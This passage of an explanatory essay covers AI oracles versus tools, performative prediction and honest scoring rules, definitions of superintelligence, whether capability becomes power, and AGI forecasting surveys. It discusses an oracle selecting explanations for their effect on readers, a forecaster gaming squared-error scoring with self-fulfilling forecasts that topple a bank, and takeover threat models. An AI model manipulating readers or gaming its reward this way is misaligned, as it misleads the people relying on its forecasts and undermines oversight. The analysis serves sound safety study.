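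Karnofsky distinguished his tool from an oracle. In the discussions he had seen, an oracle was either a hostile agent that people kept in a box or an agent carefully built to want to be helpful. He read *Thinking inside the box* as assuming the first. His tool had no desires, so there were none to contain or get right. But Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's definition doesn't require an oracle to be an agent, so a tool that only displayed answers would be one kind of oracle. Yudkowsky also used the words this way, and called Karnofsky's proposal a planning oracle that doesn't modify itself.

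Karnofsky also answered the worry about subgoals. His tool treats D as fixed. If more data would improve the result, it displays a suggestion to collect more, and a person decides. The outside steps are therefore not among its options, so the tool does not meet the first of the three conditions above, however hard it searches. On self-improvement, he thought engineers could get a better tool by running one through a fixed number of rounds of improvement.

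Yudkowsky replied later that year. He conceded that a planning oracle might be the best design, but argued that both of Karnofsky's steps were much harder than they sounded.

His objection to the calculation step was that no program can score every possible action. Even for Rubik's Cube, where the effect of every move is known, it took about thirty years of mathematics and computing to show that 20 moves are always enough to solve it. A planner that beat humans at problems like this would have to invent new methods and write new programs, as people did. This is a good reply to the idea that AGI would be a bigger Google Maps, but it doesn't show that the planner would have aims about the world, because a planner can do research on a puzzle while ranking only solutions to that puzzle.

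The objection to the display step is more damaging. A route is easy to draw on a map, but no one could read Deep Blue's reason for a chess move, which was a tree of billions of possible continuations. A plan from a superhuman system might be just as opaque, and then "summarise in a user-friendly manner" becomes a difficult task of its own. Yudkowsky translated that instruction roughly as modelling the user, predicting how each possible explanation would change the user's beliefs, and picking the explanation that brings those beliefs closest to the truth.

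Google Maps prints the top route in a fixed format that doesn't depend on any prediction of what the driver will do. A different system might test many explanations on a model of the reader and display the one with the best predicted effect. That system selects its output for its effect on a person, and it meets all three conditions even though it only prints text. Karnofsky's argument works for the fixed format. But a fixed format becomes less useful as plans get further beyond what people can follow, and the case for letting the system choose how to explain itself gets stronger.

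Yudkowsky used a reader's example to show how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that he will certainly die soon, and he believes it and takes his own life. The forecast was correct, and it met his request by ending the disease at no cost.

They also disagreed about whether tools are the natural form of software. Yudkowsky listed programs that act without asking anyone, such as those that adjust a car's fuel mixture, run factory robots or trade shares within microseconds. He seems right. Programmers keep a person in the loop when the person's judgement is worth the delay. Often it isn't, which is why there was later economic pressure to build agents.

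### A forecast that changes the chance of a bank run

The forecast about the patient came true because he heard it. An oracle rewarded only for accuracy can also give forecasts that come true because people hear them, even if it has no plan for anyone.

Suppose an oracle publicly announces the probability p that depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a certain bank. People read the forecast, and a high number frightens them. The true probability of a run then becomes

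q = 0.1 + 0.8p.

The chance of a run rises linearly with the probability the oracle announces, from 10% if it announces 0 to 90% if it announces 1. A forecast p is accurate only if it equals the chance of a run after people have heard it, so p = 0.1 + 0.8p. The only solution is p = 0.5.

Now score the oracle by squared error, a common rule for judging forecasts. The error is (1 − p)² if the run happens and p² if it doesn't, so the expected error is

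q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p².

It also equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term measures how uncertain the outcome is, and the second measures how far the announced probability is from the true one.

| Announced p | True q | Uncertainty q(1 − q) | Misstatement (p − q)² | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.0025 | 0.2125 |
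| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.0025 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The honest forecast has the worst score. An oracle that announces 0 or 1 slightly misstates the probability, but it also makes the outcome much easier to predict, which affects the score far more. If forecasts had no influence on depositors, the oracle would get the best expected score under squared error by reporting the true probability, which is why people use that measure.

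The two best forecasts tie, although the bank probably survives after one and probably fails after the other. A small change, to q = 0.12 + 0.8p, breaks the tie. Announcing 0 now gives an expected error of 0.12 and announcing 1 gives 0.08, so an oracle that only seeks the best score would announce 1 and probably bring down the bank, without any wish to harm anybody.

Whether a real system would do this depends on how its developers train it. If they train it only on old records, which its forecasts didn't affect, nothing rewards it for moving the outcome. If they publish its forecasts, score the results and keep whichever version scores best, they are selecting for influence on the outcome, whether or not they realise it. The third condition applies here too, because the effects of an answer now help determine which answer the system gives.

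### Performative prediction and its remedies

Statisticians and computer scientists call a forecast "performative" when it affects the outcome it is about. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of such forecasts in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In one of their examples, a lender predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

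They distinguish two kinds of forecast. A performatively *stable* forecast is the best one for the outcomes it produces, treating those outcomes as fixed. A performatively *optimal* forecast has the lowest error once its influence on the outcomes is included. In the bank example, 0.5 is stable, while 0 and 1 are optimal.

Perdomo and colleagues also studied forecasters that repeatedly retrain on the latest data. Suppose the oracle first announces 0.1. Runs then happen 18% of the time, so it retrains and announces 0.18, which raises the rate to 24.4%. Each round removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.5, so the forecast is about 0.46 after ten rounds. The researchers proved that retraining converges when the outcome responds weakly enough to the forecast. In the bank case, this means that q must rise by less than one point for every point added to p. Retraining therefore brings the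 oracle to the honest forecast here, even though searching for the best score would lead it away.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) looked for better scoring rules in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They showed that when forecasts can influence the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score is generally not honest. But they also proved that for questions with two possible outcomes, if the forecast's influence is limited, one can choose a rule whose best-scoring forecast is as close to honest as desired.

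For the bank, one rule that works pays the oracle

- e^(kp) × (1/k + 1 − p) if there is a run, and
- e^(kp) × (1/k − p) if there isn't.

Here k is a positive number that the designer sets. If forecasts had no influence, this rule would reward announcing the true probability, just as squared error does. When the bank's depositors hear the forecast and k is above 8, the oracle scores best by announcing p = 0.5 + 4/k. At k = 40 it announces 0.60 when the true probability is 0.58, and at k = 400 it announces 0.51 when the true probability is 0.508.

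The rule works because its rewards rise so steeply with p that the oracle gains little by making the outcome more predictable. But rewards that differ so much in scale would be hard to train with. At k = 40, the factor e^(kp) is nearly 500 million times larger for an announcement of 0.6 than for one of 0.1. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that no rule can do the same in general for questions with more than two outcomes, so the guarantee would be lost if a government rescue of the bank were added as a possible outcome.

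Another remedy they discuss is to aim for a stable forecast instead of the best score. A forecast is stable if the oracle could not improve it with the true probability held fixed at its value after the announcement. Announcing 0 makes the true probability 0.1, so 0 is not stable because 0.1 would have been a better forecast. At 0.5 no change helps, so 0.5 is stable. Aiming for stability removes the reward for influence, but the training method has to ignore the oracle's influence reliably, which is harder to guarantee than a scoring formula.

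Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, proposed scoring an oracle only on answers that nobody reads. A random device hides, say, 5% of the forecasts until the outcome is known, and only those are scored. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 0.1 if nobody sees a forecast, but 0.18 if people read a forecast of 0.1. The oracle's best answer is still 0.1. That figure is wrong once published, but it correctly states the chance of a run if no forecast were published, which a bank regulator might find more useful.

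Even a perfect reward for honesty may leave the oracle with a choice between two true forecasts. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 5% if the oracle's forecast is below 50%, because depositors ignore it, and 95% if the forecast is higher, because they panic. Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.95 would then both be true. Both have an expected squared error of 0.0475, so rewarding accuracy gives the oracle no reason to prefer either, even though the bank would probably survive the first forecast and fail after the second.

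## Degrees of superintelligence, and what "god-like" adds (2010 to today)

The more capable an oracle is than the people who read its answers, the harder it is for them to check those answers. So it matters how far a system must surpass humans to count as "superintelligent". Since 2010, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several ways of grading this, but they disagree about whether to compare the machine with an average person, the best person or a whole research field.

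### Chalmers's three grades

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's argument for an intelligence explosion using three grades:

- *AI* is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

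His version of the argument is that there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++. Good's reasoning about machines that design better machines supports the step from AI+ to AI++.

AI+ requires only a ranking of intelligence, but AI++ also requires a way to measure distances. Suppose a test gives a mouse 1 point and the most intelligent human 100. If differences count, that human is 99 points ahead of the mouse, so AI++ starts at 199. If ratios count, the human is 100 times as good, so AI++ starts at 10,000. Chalmers admits to assuming that some measure of intelligence applies to every system. Legg and Hutter's formula would be one, but its scores change with the choice of reference machine. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, complained that Chalmers had refused in a talk to define any of the three terms. The paper does define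 them, but AI++ remains loose because its threshold depends on how intelligence is measured.

Chalmers also stipulates that running faster does not by itself make a system more intelligent. He treats growth in speed as a separate process and illustrates it with a calculation that Yudkowsky published in 1996. Suppose AI designers run on the computers they design and double the speed of those computers with every two years of their own work. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, after which speed would be infinite. Chalmers points out that physical limits would stop the series before then, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near those limits.

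### Bostrom's speed, collective and quality forms

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. In his 2014 book he described three forms it could take. *Superintelligence 5*, an earlier part of the same reading-group guide to the book, summarises them.

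A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A mind running 1,000 times faster than ours would do ten years of thinking in under four days. The outside world would seem very slow to it, and a drug trial that needs two years of watching patients would still take two years. Bostrom suggests that such a mind might cope with this slowness partly by being very small or by living in a virtual world.

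A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best at tasks that divide into parts, and its builders can improve it by adding members or organising them better. But there is a limit to how much adding members helps. If one member has to do a tenth of a project alone, even a million equally fast members can't finish the project ten times as fast as one member would.

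A *quality* superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. This is more than a difference in speed, even though a person with enough paper could carry out any program by hand. At one operation per second, that person would need about 32 million years to do what a computer performing 10¹⁵ operations per second does in one second. They would also be following the program blindly, like the man in Searle's Chinese room, so none of the ideas in the result would be theirs.

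Bostrom concluded that any of the three forms could, over time, develop the technology to create the other two. Wilks (2019), a computer scientist lecturing at Gresham College, called this conclusion odd. Bostrom's conclusion seems right for speed superintelligence only if ordinary human researchers would eventually have worked out how to build better minds, since a much faster copy of them would just reach the same result much sooner.

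Bostrom and Chalmers would classify some machines differently. For example, a machine that exactly copies an average engineer but runs a million times faster is a speed superintelligence for Bostrom and only AI for Chalmers, who doesn't count the extra speed.

### Better than people, efficient and optimal

Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* grades a machine in a single domain, relative to the people it competes with or works for. Most of its examples come from board games.

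| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrahuman | Weaker than people, but with some surprising moves | Chess programs in 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | Wins some games and loses some | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | As good as exceptional people | Chess programs just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess programs in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves its play | Chess programs around 2016 |
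| Strongly superhuman | Better by orders of magnitude, or in ways that shock experts | First signs in Go programs in 2017 |
| Optimal | Perfect play | Draughts programs in 2007 |

A machine does not have to pass through these grades in order. People can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly with a little practice, so a machine that plays it optimally is still not superhuman. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, therefore defines a superintelligence as a system that is strongly superhuman or at least optimal in every cognitive domain. Requiring it to beat people at everything would rule out every possible machine, because no machine can beat a person who plays noughts and crosses perfectly.

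Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as "efficient" relative to you if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. The model for this is the stock market. The prices of large companies' shares often turn out to be wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict which way. If many investors knew that a share would rise by 10% next month, they would buy it now, which would raise the price straight away.

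An efficient agent can likewise be wrong. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but nobody should expect its estimate to be 10% too high, because it could follow the same reasoning and correct the estimate itself. The same applies to its choices, just as a beginner who sees a strong chess program make a baffling move should conclude that the move is good.

The concept helps people avoid the common mistake of predicting that a superintelligence will do X when they can already see that Y would serve its aims better. But efficiency is always relative to somebody. One Arbital entry puts chess programs at roughly the efficient grade by 2016, while the other treats them as efficient only relative to ordinary players, since a grandmaster with hours to think might still find a better move.

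That entry also argues that corporations are not superintelligences. Investors may know for years that a company is making a mistake, and its share price jumps when it fires the chief executive, so the company was not efficient relative to those investors. A commenter replied that little of importance changes at the point where a system becomes better than people in *every* way. The commenter is right that a machine could be dangerous, or enormously valuable, even if people could still point out some of its errors. Many of the conclusions that writers draw about superintelligence would follow if a system were efficient, but few of them require efficiency.

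### Google DeepMind's comparison with a research field

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues compare a superintelligence with a large group of people. They use "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already beat people at many things.

Their ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and it must do so on virtually all tasks. It should also finish perhaps ten times faster or more. Against a group of 30,000, the machine would have about a year to beat 300,000 person-years of expert work. Above ASI they place Universal AI, the theoretical limit that AIXI represents and that no program can reach.

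The definition includes the year 2010 because people get more capable as their tools improve. Without a cut-off like this, the experts could in principle use their time to build an ASI and let it solve the problem, so no machine could count as better than people.

Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system ASI when adding a large group of humans to it makes practically no difference to its performance. This is close to what Arbital calls "efficient", and they think it would probably set a higher bar than comparing the system with experts. They preferred the comparison with experts, partly because the alternative could lead people to think that humans would be obsolete. Even if people could add nothing to the machine's thinking, they would still have to direct it towards results they found worthwhile.

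Nobody can run the test they describe, because that would require hiring a whole research field and taking away everything invented after 2010. They offer it to convey scale. It sets a much higher bar than the definition from Morris and colleagues, which would already count a machine slightly better than every individual at everything as a superintelligence. Chalmers would call that machine AI+ but not AI++, and Genewein and colleagues would presumably place it between AGI and ASI.

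They don't expect AI to stop near the human level, because digital systems have six advantages that grow with computing power:

- **Input and output.** Today's language models can take in several books in seconds.
- **Processing speed.** More computing power lets a system think faster, or follow more lines of thought at once.
- **Memory.** A system can hold far more in mind than a person can, and current models have already memorised large parts of the internet.
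- **Independence from hardware.** A system can move to a better computer, possibly while it is running.
- **Exact copying.** A copy includes everything the original has learned, and its owner can pause it, back it up and start it again.
- **Shared experience.** One copy's experience can help train all the others, although watching someone else's decisions is sometimes not enough to learn how to make them.

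Processing speed leads towards Bostrom's speed superintelligence, while copying and shared experience lead towards his collective superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware per dollar improves by a factor of 1.5, spending on hardware grows by a factor of 2.5 and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective computing power by 11.25 a year, a figure the researchers round down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion. People could then run 10 billion copies of a system for every copy they can run today, which is more than one for each human alive. But more advanced systems may need much more computing power per copy, and running more copies doesn't make any single one more intelligent.

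They also mention a possible drawback, suggested by the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence. People can take in and give out very little information compared with what their brains process, and Lawrence thinks this forces them to form deep models and abstractions. A machine that can take in everything at once might never need to form them.

All these gradings concern how well a system thinks, but some writers also include what it does in the world. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) scores systems on ten axes, including autonomy, physical embodiment and economic output, and combines the scores with a weighted geometric mean. Because a geometric mean multiplies its terms, a zero on any axis makes the total zero. A superintelligent oracle that never carries out a series of actions could score zero for autonomy and therefore zero overall. Muehlhauser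 (2012) adopted a definition of intelligence as the efficient optimisation of the world, across many domains, according to an agent's preferences. This definition makes the ability to change the world part of intelligence itself.

### What "god-like" adds

Ian Hogarth, an investor in more than 50 AI start-ups, used the phrase "God-like AI" in an April 2023 *Financial Times* essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. He thought "AGI" failed to convey how enormous the technology would be. Al-Sibai, in *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God*, quotes his definition of it as a superintelligent computer that learns and develops autonomously, understands its environment without supervision and "can transform the world around it". Hogarth warned that it could be "a force beyond our control or understanding" and ended the essay with the prospect of an AI "capable of infinite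 self-improvement".

Genewein and colleagues define an ASI as a system that outperforms people at tasks. Hogarth's god-like AI must also be autonomous and have the power to transform the world. In the strongest sense of "god-like", people must also be unable to resist the system. A superintelligent oracle that only answers chemists' questions in a sealed room could therefore be an ASI without being god-like in either sense. Hogarth's "infinite" self-improvement goes further still, but it can't be literally infinite if Chalmers is right about physics.

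Hogarth used the phrase for AGI itself, which many other writers place at about human level, rather than for a stage beyond superintelligence. A reader who accepts that human-level AI is near may therefore conclude that an irresistible machine is near, which is a very different claim. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* called the phrase sensationalist and counterproductive.

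In *Ways to think about AGI*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans compares many arguments about AGI to Anselm's medieval proof of God. If you define God as something that exists, you have proved that God exists, but you won't persuade anyone. Similarly, one can define god-like AI as a system nobody could resist, but showing that a machine able to outthink a research field would be such a system also takes an argument about how ability turns into power.

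### Does ability bring power?

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that an AI that became too powerful would eventually destroy humanity. Apart from the question of its goals, the conclusion holds only if a system that starts with little besides intelligence can gain power over people who already have the money, factories and armies.

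The case that it could starts with invention. In Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would by definition be much better than people at inventing, and could quickly develop many technologies that are theoretically possible. New technology has often let a small group defeat a much larger one. Arbital adds that a strongly superhuman system may win even from a much worse starting position, just as a grandmaster can start without a queen and still beat a beginner. A digital mind also wouldn't have to work alone or at human speed. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* raises the possibility that one could gain influence so fast that it became the dominant power before people could react.

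A common objection is that the cleverest people are seldom the most powerful, which suggests that success depends more on other traits, such as determination or courage. *Human-level is not the limit*, an introductory web article, replies that developers could improve those traits by the same methods as intelligence. A simpler reply is that the cleverest person is only a little ahead of other clever people, who can understand and oppose what that person does, whereas Chalmers's AI++ is as far ahead of clever people as they are of mice.

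In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI as akin to a separate, superintelligent species. They compare it with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but are still, in their view, normal technologies. The blogger dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, says they disagree with people like Yudkowsky mainly about whether capability leads to power. People who expect a dangerous superintelligence think that more capable systems will inevitably be more powerful, so they try to keep control of the systems themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume this. They think safety depends mainly on institutions, incentives and regulation, which influence how much power people give to a capable system.

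Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability and power are different, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's example of two financial advisers shows. Human history also partly supports their view. People tens of thousands of years ago had much the same brains as people today but far less power over nature, and most of the difference comes from accumulated knowledge, tools and organisation. Bostrom, however, cites the skills of isolated bands of hunter-gatherers as evidence that humans outdo other animals largely because of better brains, and not just because they belong to a huge society.

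These two uses of history are compatible, since better brains made it possible to accumulate knowledge, and accumulating it then took a very long time. It is unclear how much of that time a superintelligence would need. It could start with nearly everything people have written down, so it wouldn't have to repeat the slowest part. But it would still need laboratories to test its inventions and factories to make them, and at first these would belong to people who could refuse to let it use them.

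That gives institutions control over the early steps, provided they use it. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan imagines chief executives leaving most or all of a company's big decisions to oracle-like AI systems. The post points out that such a system is hard to call a normal technology. The executives would also have given it a great deal of power, one decision at a time, without it having to take any. A board could in principle stop following the advice. But if every competitor followed similar advice and did better, stopping would put the company at a disadvantage, and after some years it might have nobody left who could make those decisions.

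*AI is Not Normal Technology* challenges another part of the argument, the inference that because AI's impacts arrive gradually, AI is continuous with past technologies and therefore normal. It argues that impacts may be gradual only at first. That seems a fair reply to anyone who treats slow adoption as proof of a limit, although it gives no reason to expect a sudden change.

El Louadi and Ben Romdhane object instead that Yudkowsky and Soares's book neglects present technical constraints, and that no existing system had shown an ability to improve itself autonomously. This objection depends on the state of the technology, so it is more easily outdated than Narayanan and Kapoor's. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues wrote that AI had begun, if only just, to automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction would still apply to a machine that had improved itself a great deal, because such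 a machine would need some way to act.

### Two limits in numbers

Genewein and colleagues stress that an ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and they list six kinds of limit:

- Physics limits how fast signals travel, how much information fits into a space and how little energy a computation can use.
- Experiments on things like living bodies run in real time when nobody can simulate them precisely enough.
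- Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are physically impossible.
- Measurements are never perfectly precise, which limits both prediction and control.
- Some problems need an impractical amount of computation.
- Logic puts some questions out of reach of any program, such as the halting problem in its general form.

They add that it is hard to tell from this list whether an ASI could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. The list rules out god-like AI in the theological sense, but not a system that people couldn't resist, because such a system only has to be sufficiently better than its opponents. For example, nobody can beat the best chess programs, even though they don't play perfectly. A limit matters here if it would keep the machine close to the human level, and a little arithmetic helps to show when it would.

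**Forecasting a chaotic system.** In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow rapidly. Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles at every step. If the first measurement is wrong by e, the error after n steps is 2ⁿ × e, and the forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerable size L. It therefore lasts for

n = log₂(L ÷ e) steps.

If the error doubles at each step and starts at a thousandth of what is tolerable, the forecast lasts about 10 steps. An instrument a million times more precise adds about 20 steps (log₂ 1,000,000), for a total of 30. Another million-fold improvement adds only 20 more. If each step were two days, the first improvement would add 40 days of warning, but an accurate forecast for a particular afternoon ten years ahead would still be hopeless.

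This rules out any scheme that depends on knowing the exact state of such a system far in advance. But many useful forecasts don't need the exact state. In London ten years from now, July will probably be warmer than January, even though nobody can predict whether it will rain on 14 July. Predicting 30 steps ahead could also be a decisive advantage over a rival who can predict only 10.

The limit also matters less to an AI that can act repeatedly. An agent that measures again at every step needs to predict only the next few steps, and it can use small, early pushes to keep the system it controls near its target, much as a cyclist corrects each wobble as it comes. An oracle that has to write a complete ten-year plan in a single answer can't make such corrections unless people keep coming back with new measurements. It is unclear how far this applies to wars or elections, because nobody knows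 how fast errors grow in forecasts of them.

A secret key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. With a thousand times more computing power, an attacker can search keys that are log₂(1,000), or about 10, bits longer in the same time. If the attacker could originally try every 60-bit key in a day, they could now try every 70-bit key in a day. Doing the same for 128-bit keys, a common length, would take about 3 × 10²⁰ times the original power.

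Growth in computing doesn't help much here. At the rates Genewein and colleagues report, hardware gains and rising investment multiply computing power by 3.75 a year, enough to search keys about 1.9 bits longer each year. Covering the missing 68 bits would take about 36 years at that pace. Gains in AI algorithms don't count, because they make training more efficient but don't speed up trying keys one by one.

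A superintelligence couldn't break a well-designed cipher by brute force, and the same is true of any problem where the only method is to try everything, but few problems are like that. A van could make 30 deliveries in about 2.7 × 10³² different orders, yet ordinary software finds a good route quickly because it never looks at most of the bad ones. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute force fails even in chess, and that progress comes from better ways of deciding what to search. The mathematical limits also often concern the worst case, and approximate answers to typical cases can take far less work.

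Even a sound cipher protects only against attacks on the cipher itself. An attacker can instead target other software on the computer that holds the key, or a person who knows the password. Genewein and colleagues list, among AI's recent achievements, the discovery of nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, that could give someone with limited access to a machine much wider control of it. An attacker with such a flaw might simply read the key from the machine's memory, and the key's length, whether 128 bits or 128,000, would then make no difference.

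## Surveys and forecasting questions that put dates on the definitions (2016 to today)

The choice of definition can move a forecast for the arrival of AGI or superintelligence by decades. Since 2016, researchers and forecasters have estimated dates for several competing definitions. Comparing those dates roughly shows how much of the disagreement comes from the wording.

### Every task and every occupation

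The longest-running evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. AI Impacts asks about two milestones:

- *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) is AI that can, unaided, "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- *Full automation of labour* is the point at which people could build machines to do the work of every occupation, at a lower cost and to a higher standard than human workers.

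Both definitions take cost into account, so a machine that matched the best surgeons but cost ten times as much to run would meet neither. AI Impacts also told respondents to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone would adopt it, and to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues took part in a survey. Their combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labour, those dates were 2037 and 2116. The RAND researchers Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the two 50% dates are 69 years apart.

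This is hard to make sense of, because occupations consist of tasks. If a machine can do everything a plumber does, better and more cheaply, it is difficult to see what would stop somebody from building one that works as a plumber. HLMI would therefore seem to bring full automation, or very nearly, so a consistent forecaster who expected HLMI in 2047 should expect full automation at about the same time.

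Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That doesn't fit the question, which was only about whether machines *could* do the work. But some respondents may have read it the same way, since "full automation of labour" sounds like a world in which nobody has a job. If so, they were dating a different event from the one AI Impacts described.

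AI Impacts doesn't know what causes the gap, but the two questions differed in more than their definitions. Different researchers answered each one. Those who got the HLMI question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those who got the automation question first considered particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about that job first probably led them to give a later date for automating all jobs.

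Even when the definition stays the same, the way a question is asked can change the forecast. AI Impacts asks some people how likely a milestone is by a given year, and asks others by what year it will have a given probability. Both formats ask about the same probability distribution, so the answers should agree, but Sarma and colleagues report that such framing effects can move estimates by ten to fifteen years.

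The published dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024) describes the procedure in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines*. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst fits a curve to each person's three points, then combines the curves. Both steps require judgement. The combined curve also hides a lot of disagreement. If three researchers gave HLMI a 90%, a 50% and a 10% chance of arriving by 2047, their average would be 50%, although one thought it very likely and another thought it very unlikely.

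The survey forecasts have also changed over time. In 2016, 352 researchers put HLMI at 2061 and expected the automation of all jobs to take about 120 years. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes how AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 with the same definition of an expert. The medians were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for full automation. A year later they were 2047 and 2116. ChatGPT had come out in between, but AI Impacts had also widened the survey from two publication venues to six. In the newest survey in the series, published in September 2026, the forecast for HLMI was 2042.

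The HLMI median moved by 13 years during the year in which ChatGPT appeared, while replacing "every task" with "every occupation" moved the 2023 median by 69. This suggests that researchers don't have stable forecasts for events this remote, and that the wording, the order of the questions and the examples influence their answers. The 69-year gap is therefore not a reliable measure of how far apart the definitions are.

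### Two checklists on Metaculus

Metaculus is a forecasting website where anyone can submit a probability distribution for a question and revise it later. Its questions need criteria that an administrator can check, so they define general AI by a list of tests rather than by a comparison with all human workers.

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks for a single system that can:

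- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges exchange typed messages with people and programs and try to tell them apart;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about pronouns (in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", what is too big?);
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
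- learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

A "single" system has to be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example, or describe its progress in the game, so four specialised programs behind one menu wouldn't count.

A harder question on the same site concerns the "first general AI system". Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* reproduces most of its criteria. Again a single system must meet all of them:

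- It passes a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who are trying to expose it.
- Given a suitable robot body and written instructions, it assembles a complicated model car, such as a 1:8 scale Ferrari.
- It averages at least 90% on a large set of questions from many academic fields, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each.

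Separate AI systems have done much of what the weak list requires. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, well above the 600 that marked the 75th percentile in 2016. By 2022, language models trained specially for Winograd puzzles had scored above 90% on them. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that people took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute tests when it was instructed to adopt a human persona. A program called Go-Explore had mastered *Montezuma's Revenge* years earlier, but it needed far more than 100 hours of play and couldn't discuss the game.

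The question has stayed open because these were different systems, and because some of the conditions are hard to verify. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, and an outsider can't easily show otherwise. The question's title also requires somebody to have "devised, tested, and publicly announced" the system. A company that sells coding assistants has little reason to spend money proving that its model can explore 24 rooms in an old Atari game. A system could therefore be far more useful than the one the list was meant to describe and still not settle the question.

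The list could also be too easy. A developer who cared only about passing could train one model on these four tasks, and the model might be poor at everything else. Requiring a unified system makes that harder but not impossible. Passing would be decent evidence of weak AGI, but four tasks are too few to establish breadth in Morris and colleagues' sense.

On 26 October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for the first general AI system. The middle half of the forecasters' probability ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 for weakly general AI, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the harder general AI question. The earliest of these dates had already passed, so either the forecasters gave about one chance in four that a qualifying system already existed and only lacked official recognition, or some of them hadn't updated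 their forecasts.

The medians had moved a lot over the previous year. The June 2026 figures come from an earlier copy of the Metaculus question list.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

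Until July, the weak date moved later while the harder one moved a little earlier. Then the weak date moved about a year earlier and the harder one about two years earlier. Together, these changes narrowed the gap between the two dates from more than five and a half years to a little over three.

The contrast is greater over a longer period. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* listed the forecasts of 2022: 2028 for Metaculus' weak test, 2040 for its harder one, and 2061 for HLMI in the first AI Impacts survey. Since then, the date for the harder test has moved about ten years earlier, while the date for the weak test has hardly changed. One plausible reason is that the weak test's date was already too near in 2022 to fall much. Another is that some of the test's remaining obstacles are administrative, and better models don't remove those.

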